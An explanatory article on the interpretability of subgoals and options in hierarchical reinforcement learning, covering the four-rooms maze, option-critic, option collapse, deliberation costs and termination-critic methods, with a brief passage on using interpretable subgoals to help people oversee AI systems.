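# Interpretability of subgoals discovered by hierarchical reinforcement learning

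## Options, subgoals and what would make them interpretable

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to divide a task into parts. One level of the agent picks the next part, and another carries it out. The hierarchy helps most when a task takes hundreds or thousands of actions, because learning about each action separately then becomes slow.

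People often break tasks into parts of this kind. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses a recipe for beef bourguignon as its example. One step is "cut 4 carrots into slices", with no instructions about which muscles to contract. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes hierarchical policies among the ways to make an agent's behaviour understandable, for much the same reason. But recipes are written for other people to follow, whereas an agent that finds its own parts usually does so by pursuing reward, and they may look nothing like the steps a person would write down.

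### The four-rooms grid

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, illustrated their theory with a small maze of four rooms, and researchers have used it ever since. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, give its size as 13 by 13 cells, of which 104 are free and the rest are wall. The map below follows the code in lweitkamp's public implementation, *option-critic-pytorch*. N, W, E and S mark the four doorways. A is a starting cell and G a goal, both chosen for the example that follows.

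```
#############
#A....#.....#
#.....#.....#
#.....N.....#
#.....#.....#
#.....#.....#
##W####.....#
#.....###E###
#.....#.....#
#.....#.....#
#.....S.....#
#.....#....G#
#############
```

The *state* is the agent's situation, which in this maze is the cell it occupies. An *action* is a single move up, down, left or right. In the 1999 version, a move goes in the intended direction two-thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action.

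The *return* is the total reward from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a discount slightly below 1. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) used γ = 0.99 in this grid. The shortest path from A to G takes 20 moves, so if no move slips, the single reward arrives on the twentieth and the return is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.826.

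The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the value of the state. For an agent that otherwise walks the shortest path, moving up at A hits the wall and wastes a move. The return falls to 0.818, so the advantage of moving up is about −0.008. Moving right or down has an advantage of zero, since both lie on shortest paths.

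### Options and one journey

An *option* is a sub-policy with a rule for where it may start and a rule for when it stops. Sutton and colleagues write it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the initiation set, the states in which the agent may start the option. π is the option's internal policy, which selects actions while the option runs. β is the termination function, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there and returns control. Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains states with a door present, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the termination function ends the option when the door is open.

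The maze has eight hand-written options, two for each room. Each option takes the agent from anywhere in its room to one of the room's two doorways. Its initiation set is the room's cells plus the other doorway, and its internal policy follows a shortest path to the target doorway. The termination probability β is 0 inside the room and 1 everywhere else, including the doorways.

Ignoring slips for now, an agent with these options can travel from A to G as follows. At A it can choose "go to N" or "go to W", and it picks "go to N". The option's internal policy then selects every move, and after seven moves the agent reaches the doorway at N. There β is 1, so the option ends and control returns to the upper level. The agent again has two options, to go through the new room to E or back through the old room to W. It picks "go to E" and arrives after another seven moves.

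The last leg is different. G is a corner, and none of the eight options stops at a corner. The agent has to finish with six single actions, which Sutton and colleagues treat as options that always last exactly one step. In all it has made 20 moves but only eight decisions. (It could also have gone by W and S. That route takes 20 moves too.)

Researchers call this scheme *call-and-return* because the agent picks an option, follows it until it terminates, and then picks again. Slips cause little disruption. The option's internal policy specifies an action for every cell of the room, so an agent that slips sideways continues from the new cell. If it slips out through the wrong doorway, the option ends and the upper level chooses again.

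Values carry over to options, except that the discount has to cover the whole time the option runs. Taking "go to N" at A earns nothing for seven moves and leaves the agent 13 moves from the goal, where the value is 0.99¹², or 0.886. Discounting that by 0.99⁷ gives 0.826 again. Bacon and colleagues define an option's advantage in a state as the value of the option there minus the value of the state. At N, going back to W would mean reaching G in 21 moves instead of 13, so that option has a value of 0.818 and an advantage of about −0.07.

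An environment like the maze, where each decision lasts one step, is formally called a Markov decision process (MDP). In a semi-Markov decision process, a decision can last any number of steps. In their 1999 paper, Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP together with a fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, so known methods of planning and learning apply to whole options as they do to single moves.

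Options can spread accurate values through a maze much faster than single actions. Sutton and colleagues computed values by repeated sweeps over a maze with a doorway as the goal. After two sweeps, accurate values had spread only two cells from the goal with single actions, but had reached every cell with doorway options. When the goal was inside a room, however, an agent that learned with doorway options alone ended up worse than agents that also had single actions, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between doorways. Options that a person finds clear can therefore still be wrong for the task.

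The designers supplied those eight options and their names. In most later work, researchers try to have the agent construct its own options. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) call this problem option discovery in *Discovering Temporal Structure*.

### Managers and workers

In an older design, the higher level gives orders to the lower level instead of choosing from a set of fixed behaviours. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) models this design on a feudal estate. The system divides a maze into quarters, and each quarter into quarters, down to single squares, with a manager for each region at each scale. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring region, or to search for the goal within the current one.

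The arrangement follows two principles. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its subordinate only for carrying out its order, even if the order was mistaken, and gives no reward for reaching the goal by disobeying. Lower levels can therefore become competent long before the whole system has ever succeeded. Under *information hiding*, each level has only the information it needs. A manager represents the maze at the coarseness of its own orders, and a subordinate has no access to the order its manager was given.

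In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first but later became much faster. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They warn that they made little effort to tune either method, so the results are weak evidence about speed. The lasting contribution is the division of labour between levels. Later systems mostly keep two levels, a *manager* that sets subgoals and a *worker* that acts to achieve them. A *subgoal* may be a state to reach, a direction to move in, or an outcome described in words. The worker receives an *intrinsic reward* for achieving it, separate from the task's reward.

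Dayan and Hinton also point out that subordinates do not need to understand their orders at the start. They learn to maximise reward while an order is in force, and an order's meaning to a subordinate is the way it changes the subordinate's choices. A person can still understand the orders in their maze because the designers fixed all five in advance, and "east" means east. If the manager invents its own orders, subordinates can learn to follow them just as well, but a person may have no idea what they mean.

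### Three questions about a learned part

People who call a learned part "meaningful" can have quite different things in mind, and it helps to ask three questions separately.

One is whether the part is *grounded*, meaning that there is a definite condition for having achieved it. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a pair of a compact code for the goal and a function that measures progress towards it. Anyone with that function can check whether the agent achieved the goal. "Be in cell N" is grounded, and so is "be in any of these nine cells", even if the nine are scattered over all four rooms in no pattern.

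Another test is whether a person can name the subgoal so that someone who hears the name can predict what the agent will do. "Go to the north doorway" passes. The nine scattered cells fail, even though the condition is exact. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) gives a more realistic case, a robot that grabs a cup from a cluttered table. If the subgoal is to reproduce a complete state, it fixes the position of every object on the table, not only the cup. An onlooker would call it "grab the cup" and would not expect the robot to fail because someone had moved a plate.

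The remaining question is whether the agent's behaviour depends on the subgoal. Suppose a manager sends "go to N" at cell A, and the worker walks to N. The worker may be following the message, or it may have learned to ignore messages and always take the route by N and E. In both cases the message is grounded, has a good name and correctly predicts this route. Telling the cases apart requires changing the message to "go to W" and watching where the worker goes. If it still walks to N, the subgoal was not affecting its route.

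Conversely, behaviour can depend on an option that has no clear goal or descriptive name. For example, an agent's upper level might choose between option 2 and option 3, which are just numbers with no goal attached. If swapping one number for the other changes the route every time, behaviour depends on the choice. But no condition defines when "option 3" has been achieved, and if its turns and stopping places follow no visible pattern, we can't give it a descriptive name either.

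*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its answer. In its example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model. A subgoal with a good name but no influence on the worker is likewise plausible but unfaithful.

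An agent's performance is a poor guide to whether its options are interpretable. Liu and Jing found that adding options could improve an agent's results in the four-rooms grid even when every option had to stop after a single step, which is too short to count as a distinct part of the agent's behaviour. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) reports options that persist for a moderate time in the same maze, but cautions that this is not evidence of specialised meaning. Learned options can also become useless as parts of behaviour, a failure called option collapse.

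### Checking work part by part

Interpretable subgoals would help people oversee AI systems. As these systems take on longer tasks, a person checking the work cannot follow every action, and judging only the final result may come too late or miss how the system got there. Checking the work part by part is a natural compromise. Klissarov and colleagues compare the forces at a robot's joints, from which an observer can learn almost nothing, with a sequence of skills such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person can follow and correct. They add that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can follow in this way. The checker needs to understand each part and judge it separately from the others. This requires a condition for success to check the part against and a usable name, so that the checker knows what to expect. If the worker ignores its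 subgoals, approving them does not check what the worker does.

Language models that divide up work have much the same structure. One instance, the *orchestrator*, splits the task and assigns each piece to a *sub-agent*, which may be another copy of the same model. JARVIS-1, a system that Klissarov and colleagues describe, is similar, except that a separate controller carries out the actions. A language model writes short-range subgoals and passes them one at a time to the controller, which runs until it achieves the subgoal, reaches a step limit or meets an error. This is call-and-return execution, as with options, but the controller receives a sentence instead of an option number. After an error, the language model makes a new plan.

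Naming a subgoal can be hard even when it is written as a sentence anyone can read, because the text can mislead. *State over Tokens* (2025) reviews evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out often resembles a logical derivation without matching the computation that produced the answer. An orchestrator's instructions could have a similar defect. If the instruction is "check the figures in part two", a sub-agent might do something else, or the phrase might leave open what counts as having checked them.

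## Why the reward does not single out one decomposition

An agent that discovers its own subgoals often has only the task's reward to learn from. Many decompositions of a task, some sensible and some absurd, earn exactly the same reward, so reward alone cannot make the agent prefer subgoals that a person can name. This problem is called *underdetermination*.

### Same moves, same return

A hierarchy here means a set of options together with the upper-level policy that chooses among them. In terms of behavior, it is a rule for choosing single actions, and this rule may depend on the past as well as the current state because earlier decisions determine which option is in control. Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, apply the standard result that no such rule earns more than the best policy that depends on the current state alone. A hierarchy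 can match that policy because single actions count as one-step options, so the highest possible value is the same with or without a hierarchy.

Suppose every option in a hierarchy follows the same optimal policy, π*, whenever it is in control. The probabilities of the next action, reward and state then depend only on the current state, not on which option is running. This holds at every step, so all such hierarchies have the same expected return, and no hierarchy has a higher one.

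### Counting the ways to divide four rooms

The four-rooms grid has 103 free cells besides the goal, G. We can assign each of them a number from 1 to 4 to mark which of four options controls it. All four options follow the same optimal policy for reaching G. Option 2, for instance, continues while the agent is on cells marked 2 and terminates on any other cell, where the upper level picks the option with that cell's number.

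There are 4¹⁰³ ways to number the cells, or about 10⁶², and all of them produce identical behaviour, even when the agent slips. Treating numberings that differ only by swapping the options' numbers as the same divides the total by only about 24. Even if we count only the 20 cells that the agent occupies on its way from A to G without slipping, there are about a trillion ways to number them.

Four of these numberings show how different the hierarchies can be. In the room-by-room numbering, each doorway has the number of the room it leads into on the way to the goal.

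| Numbering | Decisions from A to G | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Same number everywhere | 1 | 0.826 |
| One number per room | 3 | 0.826 |
| Two numbers alternating like a chessboard | 20 | 0.826 |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 15 | 0.826 |

A person could describe the parts of the second hierarchy as leaving one room for the next. The first hierarchy also has a clear description, "go to the goal", but that is the whole task. Both the first hierarchy and the chessboard, where control changes at every step, are cases of option collapse. An agent with either of these two already earns the maximum reward, so changing its hierarchy would not increase the reward.

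### What could break the tie

A designer can favour some numberings over others by adding a criterion besides return. One such criterion is a small penalty for each decision, which Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, call a deliberation cost. This penalty favours the room-by-room numbering over the chessboard, but it favours a single option even more, because a single option needs only one decision. Another criterion is description length, the number of bits needed to write the hierarchy down. A random numbering takes two bits per cell, or 206 in all, and a numbering by room takes far fewer, but giving every cell the same number takes fewer still. With only one goal, both criteria therefore favour a hierarchy that has collapsed to a single option.

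Limits on the lower level work differently, because they can prevent some hierarchies from reproducing the optimal policy. Suppose an option can sense its position within a room but not which room it is in. In the north-west room, the optimal move from the cell beside N is to the right. At the same position in the north-east room, a move to the right hits the outer wall. An option that controls both cells must follow the same policy in both and will lose some return, so the reward now favours switching options between rooms. Dayan and Hinton's feudal system imposes a limit of this general kind through information hiding.

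Designers can also force an option to stop after a fixed number of steps, as in methods that Klissarov and colleagues describe. A limit of ten would rule out a single option for the 20-move journey. But the remaining division with the fewest options would put the boundary halfway, three moves past N, where a person would see no reason to stop.

### Planning time

Options can also save computation when an agent plans. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) measure this computation by counting the sweeps that value iteration, a standard planning method, needs before every state's value is within a chosen error of the optimum. They study two problems involving *point options*, which can start in exactly one state and stop in exactly one state. The first is to find the fewest point options that bring the number of sweeps down to a given limit. The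 second is to find at most k point options that minimize the number of sweeps.

Both problems are NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size unless P = NP. The proof starts from set cover, a known hard problem in which the task is to choose as few overlapping groups of items as possible so that every item is in at least one chosen group. Jinnai and colleagues build an environment in which each item is a state three steps from the goal, and the first step leads to a state that stands for one of the item's groups. Two sweeps cannot carry the goal's value back three steps, but a point option from a group's state to the goal shortens the path to two steps for every item in that group. Finding the fewest options that make two sweeps enough is therefore the same as finding the fewest groups that cover all the items.

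Even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. For environments without randomness, Jinnai and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an option set larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows logarithmically with the problem's size. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do fundamentally better. An agent that aims to minimise planning time will therefore usually have to accept an approximate answer, which may differ between algorithms.

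Even an exact search may not find a unique best decomposition. In an 11-by-11 version of four rooms, researchers found the best sets of up to four options by trying every combination. Several sets could tie for best, so they showed one chosen arbitrarily. Its options lay close to the doorways, which gives some support to the hope that efficient options will also be recognisable.

That result depends on the restriction to point options. The same researchers point out that if any option is allowed, the best choice is a single option that follows the optimal policy. They also show that a general option can combine unrelated behaviours. In their nine-state example, a single option starts in either of two states and follows two separate routes to two different ends. Having few options therefore does not guarantee that each one is simple enough to name.

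### Subtasks that keep the task's reward

Another approach is to give each option a subtask of its own. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose subtasks in which the option still collects the task's ordinary rewards until it stops. It then receives a stopping value for the state s where it stopped:

z(s) = v(s) + b·x(s)

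Here v(s) is the estimated value of state s in the main task, x(s) measures a feature of s, and b sets the size of the bonus for that feature. For a doorway subtask, x is 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Without the bonus, the subtask would be close to the main task, and solving it would probably add nothing new.

They tested the idea in a two-room maze, with a field between the start and the doorway where every step gives a reward of −1. An option trained only to take the shortest path to the doorway went straight through the field. With a moderate bonus, the reward-respecting option went around it. Planning with that option was much faster than planning with single actions, while the shortest-path option made planning slower. But with a very large bonus, the reward-respecting option also went straight through the field.

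Sutton and colleagues call their method a partial solution to option discovery because someone or something still has to choose the features. In their four-room test, they chose the four doorways themselves, so the options came with ready-made names. Even these names can be misleading. In the two-room maze, the doorway option heads for the doorway from most cells, but from cells near the goal it heads for the goal. A person who knew the option only as "go to the doorway" would predict the wrong moves there.

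### Several goals

A single option can solve one task, but it can't lead to many different goals unless it receives the current goal as input. Wan and Sutton use this limit to narrow the choice of options. Their objective, summed over several tasks, favors high return and a small total number of options to consider on the way to the goal. When there are more tasks than options, the agent cannot keep a separate option for each task, so a useful option has to cover part of a path that several solutions share.

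One example has two rooms, with the start in the left room and four possible goals in the right. The agent has four single-step actions and can learn one option. The best place for the option to stop is the first cell inside the right room. If it stopped in the doorway, the agent would need an extra decision to step through, whatever the goal. If it continued past the first cell, it would make a wrong move for at least one of the goals. Having several goals therefore fixes the stopping place quite precisely, but one cell past the doorway, which most people would probably name as the subgoal.

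Much more freedom remains in the four-rooms grid. Suppose the goal can be any of the 20 cells in the south-east room, and only the upper level receives the goal as input. The best move inside that room depends on the goal, so an option that never terminates there will make the wrong move for some goals. If we ignore slips, each cell in the north-east and south-west rooms, and each of the four doorways, has a move that is best for every goal. Those 59 cells can be shared among four options in 4⁵⁹ ways, about 3 × 10³⁵, without reducing the return. A penalty for each decision would favour a single option for all 59 cells, which a person could call "go to the south-east room".

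If goals can lie in any room, more than one decomposition is sensible. The 1999 paper has eight options, each leading to a particular doorway. Wan and Sutton's hand-designed comparison has two, one travelling clockwise through the rooms and the other anticlockwise, and both stop on entering a new room. Both hand-designed sets are easy to understand, though they divide the same maze differently. Wan and Sutton's learned options also seemed to stop at room entrances, and planning with them took about as much computation as planning with the hand-designed pair.

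In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Simşek (2024) chose options directly by how often they could be reused. They trained an agent to reach 100 random goals in a maze of nine rooms, cut its journeys into four-action pieces and grouped similar pieces. A group scored highly if it appeared in many successful journeys, made up a large share of all the pieces and was spread widely across the journeys. Most of the eight top-scoring groups led through bottlenecks such as doorways, but the highest-scoring one moved away from its starting cell in every sensible direction. This behaviour is useful almost everywhere, but it is hard to name in a way that would predict the agent's next moves.

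### What training might select

Training may still end in a meaningful decomposition. The count gives all optimal numberings equal weight, but a learning agent does not pick one at random. It starts with particular settings and changes them in small steps. A neural network also tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so options arranged in a chessboard pattern are less likely than options that cover large connected patches.

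Different decompositions earn exactly the same reward only at the optimum, which agents with limited data often don't reach. A hierarchy that crosses a room in one decision may find the goal sooner than one that makes a new decision at every step, and so earn more during training. Klissarov and colleagues note that hierarchical agents typically give up some performance to learn from less data.

There is some evidence of such selection in four rooms. Bacon and colleagues used their option-critic method to train options from the task's reward alone, and the options were more likely to stop near doorways. In their 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues got a more mixed result with another implementation. In a representative run, one option usually carried the agent from the start to a doorway and another carried it from there to the goal, which is easy to follow. But some options looked random over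 most of the maze, and the method rarely produced four that were distinct and useful. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of a stopping bonus.

Every route between rooms passes through a doorway, so an agent updates its termination probabilities there especially often. These frequent updates alone might produce the stops near doorways.

Researchers could help settle the matter by training the same agent many times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the divisions after matching up the option numbers. If the runs earn the same return but divide the maze differently, the division depends on the seed and the reward does not determine it. If the divisions agree, something in the task or the training favours that division. Researchers could look for the cause by, for example, replacing the neural network with a table that has a separate entry for each cell, or moving the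 start so that the agent uses different doorways.

Agreement between runs would not be enough to show that the options are interpretable, since every run could collapse in the same way. People would also need to watch some journeys, name the options, and use those names to predict what the agent does in other journeys.

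## Option-critic: learning options from reward alone

Bacon and colleagues designed option-critic so that an agent could learn its options from the task's reward alone, without subgoals, intrinsic rewards or demonstrations. The designer chooses only the number of options. The agent jointly learns each option's internal policy and termination function, along with the upper-level policy that picks between options. Any option can start in any state, so option-critic does not need the initiation sets in the 1999 definition.

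### The value of an option in progress

The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which an *actor* selects actions and a *critic* estimates how good they are. In option-critic, the critic estimates the value of options as well as actions. Write ω for an option, π_ω for its internal policy and β_ω for its termination function. The value of running ω in state s is

Q_Ω(s, ω) = Σ_a π_ω(a | s) · Q_U(s, ω, a)

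This is an average over the actions the option might take, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. The value of a single action a, taken while ω is in control, is

Q_U(s, ω, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · U(ω, s′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The last quantity, U, is the value of arriving in s′ with ω still in control:

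U(ω, s′) = (1 − β_ω(s′)) · Q_Ω(s′, ω) + β_ω(s′) · V_Ω(s′)

On arrival, the option either continues, which is worth Q_Ω, or stops and lets the upper level choose again, which is worth V_Ω.

Suppose the agent in the four-rooms grid arrives at doorway N under an option that heads back to W. Continuing with that option is worth 0.818, and choosing an option again is worth 0.886. If the option stops at N with probability 0.5, arriving there is worth 0.852. Raising that probability to 0.6 increases the value to 0.859.

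### The two gradients

Training changes the agent's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. That direction is called the gradient. For the parameters θ of the internal policies, it is

Σ_{s,ω} μ(s, ω) Σ_a (∂π_ω(a | s) / ∂θ) · Q_U(s, ω, a)

The weight μ(s, ω) measures how often the agent is in state s with option ω in control, with later visits counting for less. The formula makes each option more likely to take high-value actions in the states where it runs.

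For the parameters ϑ of the termination functions, the gradient is

−Σ_{s′,ω} μ(s′, ω) · (∂β_ω(s′) / ∂ϑ) · A_Ω(s′, ω)

Here μ weights arrivals in s′ under option ω, and A_Ω = Q_Ω − V_Ω is the option's advantage. In the example, the advantage at N is about −0.07. Because of the minus sign in front, the update makes the option more likely to stop there. A positive advantage would make it less likely to stop.

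After every move, the agent updates the critic, adjusts the current option's policy and termination function β, and then uses β to decide whether to continue with that option or switch to another. The critic learns faster than the options, so the options are adjusted using reasonably current estimates.

Both gradients measure how a small change affects the return for the whole task. Bacon and colleagues contrast this with methods that train an option to reach its own subgoal and ignore how changing the option affects everything else. But neither formula contains a goal for the option, so someone trying to understand the agent has no success condition to check a trained option against.

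### Why the options shrink

Suppose the upper level always picks the option with the highest value. V_Ω(s) is then the value of the best option in s, and the advantage of the current option is

A_Ω(s, ω) = Q_Ω(s, ω) − max_ω′ Q_Ω(s, ω′)

No option is worth more than the best one, so the advantage is never positive. When the current option is the best, the advantage is zero and β stays where it is. Otherwise the advantage is negative and β goes up. If β has a separate value for each state and option, nothing in training ever lowers it, as Liu and Jing also point out in their 2026 re-examination of the method. (An upper level that sometimes chooses at random softens this a little. V_Ω is then an average, so the best option can have a small positive advantage.)

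Errors in the critic's estimates make the drift worse. Once several options have learned good routes, their true values are nearly equal, so which one looks best depends on noise. With four equally good options and independent errors, the current option looks best only a quarter of the time, and its β goes up the rest of the time. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) gives such noise as part of the reason options tend to end up as single actions late in training. Stopping also doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the upper level can pick the same option again.

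Bacon and colleagues expected this shrinkage, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. In their Atari experiments, they counteracted it by adding a margin of 0.01 to the advantage in the termination gradient. Suppose the best option in some state has a value of 0.82. If the current option has a value of 0.80, its advantage is −0.02. The margin raises this to −0.01, which is still negative, so β goes up. If the current option has a value of 0.815, the margin raises its advantage from −0.005 to +0.005, so β goes down.

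The agent therefore learns to keep an option whose value is within 0.01 of the best. In the four-rooms grid, when the best value is 0.82, one wasted move lowers an option's value by about 0.008 and two lower it by about 0.016. The agent would keep an option that bumps into a wall once, but would tend to terminate one that takes a step backwards, which wastes two moves.

The margin also gives the best option a positive advantage of 0.01, so its β falls wherever it is best. If one option is best everywhere, it eventually almost never terminates, so a margin that prevents constant switching can leave a single option doing the whole task.

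### The original results

In the four-rooms test, the goal was in the east doorway, and the agent started each attempt, or *episode*, in a random cell. One move in three failed and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the south-east room. Bacon and colleagues averaged 350 runs and compared option-critic with two agents that could choose only single actions. Option-critic learned the first task about as fast as the other two agents and recovered faster after the goal moved.

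The tendency to stop near doorways appeared with both four and eight options. Kamat and Precup (2020), in *Diversity Enriched Option-Critic*, found the same tendency when they ran option-critic themselves. In both cases the evidence is a map of termination probabilities that readers have to judge by eye, and one of the doorways was the goal for the first 1,000 episodes. The maps also show only where options stop, so if all four options tend to stop at doorways, readers still can't tell which doorway each one leads to.

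The next test was Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball through a maze of irregular obstacles. It can speed the ball up or slow it down, horizontally or vertically, or leave it alone. Agents with two, three or four options all found nearly optimal solutions within 40 episodes. In one run with four options, successful trajectories used all four, and one option was consistently in control near the target. This pattern shows where that option runs, but not how it steers the ball.

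Bacon and colleagues then trained agents with eight options on four Atari games, using the screen image as input. In three of the games, the agents outscored DQN, an earlier method that chooses single actions. But the most readable options came from a separate run of Seaquest, a submarine game, with only two options. One option's move sequences included the up button, and the other's included the down button. Bacon and colleagues called this solution easy to interpret and noted that another method, which divides up a graph of the game's states, had found options with a similar structure.

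The names "up" and "down" let a person predict something about the submarine's next moves, but they don't explain why it changes direction, which could be to reach a target, avoid an enemy or get more oxygen. Bacon and colleagues did not offer comparable descriptions for the eight-option agents.

### Three forms of collapse

Kamat and Precup list three forms of option collapse: options shrink to single actions, one option takes over the whole task, or several options become very similar.

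Harb and colleagues observed the shrinkage in Atari games. Without a penalty for switching options, the average termination probability quickly rose to 100%, so each option lasted one step. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) describe both shrinkage and takeover by a single option, and attribute them to badly chosen hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training.

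Chunduru and Precup (2022), in *Attention Option-Critic*, report a four-rooms run in which one of four options took over. It was in control 88.12% of the time, another option had the remaining 11.88%, and two were never used. Kamat and Precup suggest that takeovers happen because an option that looks slightly worse early on soon loses control, so it gets little further training and has no chance to catch up.

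Near-copies are harder to spot, because the agent may appear to be using several options. In *Disentangling Options with Hellinger Distance Regularizer*, Hyun, Choi and Kwak (2019) trained option-critic on the Atari game Hero and found that the agent almost always used one of two options. These had almost the same action probabilities in the same states, so switching between them changed very little, even though they seemed to cover different parts of the game on a plot of game states.

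Constant switching can make the options copies of one another. If β is 1 everywhere, U(ω, s′) equals V_Ω(s′), so the value of an action no longer depends on which option took it. Every option then learns from the same action values and tends towards the same best action in each state.

### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues introduce a deliberation cost, which penalizes the agent by η whenever an option stops. They reason that following a chosen option takes little computation, but choosing one takes more. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, the average penalty per step is η(1 − γκ). This is the full η for an option that always stops after one step, and about 0.11η when κ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

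The termination gradient adds the charge η to the advantage A, just as it adds the margin of 0.01. Harb and colleagues tested one version that counts only the immediate charge and another that also counts future charges.

Their clearest example is Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. Without the cost, the agent switched options at every step. With it, the agent kept each option for long stretches and ended it only at certain intersections. These are natural places to switch, because between intersections the agent can only go forwards or back, so a new choice rarely gains enough to outweigh the cost. Someone watching could learn to predict where decisions happen. Harb and colleagues also report that the options specialised in particular situations, but their evidence is a coloured path from the game, and they don't describe what any one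 option does.

Choosing η is difficult. In Hero, the score rose from 2,625 with no penalty to 20,100 with η = 0.02 in the simpler version, but it was zero with η = 0.005 in the version that counts future penalties. The right η also depends on the scale of the rewards, since a penalty that matters in one game is negligible in a game with much higher scores.

Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, applied the cost to simulated robots with two options each. In one task, a one-legged robot had to get past slippery blocks. One option hopped along between blocks, and both helped the robot cross them. Only the agent with options learned to get past the blocks. In the standard tasks, which have no such obstacles, one option helped the robot gain speed at the start, and the other then ran for the rest of the task. The method therefore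 produced a readable division of the task when its parts were visibly different, but otherwise one option nearly took over.

Researchers are still working on how to choose the cost. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, from November 2026, replaces the fixed η, which designers had to set by hand, with a cost that the agent learns for each state and option. Like the fixed cost, the learned cost mainly affects how long options last and does not give an option a purpose.

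### Stopping in a predictable place

Harutyunyan and colleagues went further and removed the task's reward from the termination function. In their termination critic, the internal policies still learn from the reward, but each option learns to stop in a small set of places. Training minimizes the entropy of the option's final state, H(X_f | ω), which measures how uncertain that state is. An option that always stops at doorway N has an entropy of zero. One that stops equally often at N and W has an entropy of one bit, and one that is equally likely to stop in any of the 104 free cells has 6.7 bits.

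"The Termination Critic" compared its method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in a four-room maze, using a view from above as input. The goal switched between eight locations, and only the upper level was given its current location. Option-critic with the deliberation cost tended to learn termination probabilities of zero everywhere or one everywhere, the two extremes that the cost was supposed to avoid. The termination critic learned options that were likely to terminate in small regions and unlikely to terminate elsewhere, and it learned the task faster.

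Of the repairs to option-critic, Harutyunyan and colleagues' algorithm comes closest to giving options grounded subgoals. If an option nearly always stops in one small region, a person can check whether it got there. But stopping at any single cell satisfies the measure equally well, whether the cell is a doorway or an arbitrary spot by a wall. In a small test environment, they found that the algorithm favours states the agent visits often. This could help because agents often pass through doorways, but a frequently visited state may not have a useful name. The algorithm also didn't always settle on one region per option.

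In a further experiment, Harutyunyan and colleagues compared sets of four options by how much they sped up planning. The learned options did about as well as the better sets of options that led to randomly chosen cells. Predictable endings generally helped planning even when they were arbitrary, so an option's usefulness depended little on whether it stopped somewhere meaningful.

### Making the options different

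Predictable endings don't prevent two options from stopping in the same place. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) therefore replaces predictability with a measure of diversity, which uses an estimate of which option was running, given where it started and stopped. Kamat and Precup look at actions instead. They add a bonus to the task's reward:

R_aug = (1 − τ) · R + τ · R_bonus

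The bonus is large in states where the options have very different action probabilities, and τ sets its weight. It improved performance on simulated robots, but the agent could still come to rely on a single option because the termination rule had not changed. Kamat and Precup then changed that rule so that options learn to stop in states where they differ more than usual. The aim is for the agent to choose between options when they offer real alternatives.

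In four rooms with a moving goal, the full method learned the first task about as fast as option-critic, and it reached the goal in almost 70 fewer steps after the goal moved. On the simulated robots, the full method kept using both options, while one option came to dominate in ordinary option-critic. The full method learned more slowly at first because it had to train both options, and it needed more experience as the number of options grew.

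Some of the behaviour is easy to describe. In a room with a red box as the goal, one option turned on the spot until the box came into view, and the other then moved towards it. "Look around" and "approach" are good names, and each predicts the agent's next movements. In a T-shaped maze, the agent switched between options in the long corridor while either goal was still possible, then used a single option for the rest of the way. But these examples come from individual sample runs, and nobody tested whether the names would hold in others. On the red-box task, the method scored about the same as an agent without options.

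Hyun and colleagues pushed options apart more directly. They used the *Hellinger distance*, which compares two probability distributions P and Q:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ_i (√P_i − √Q_i)² )

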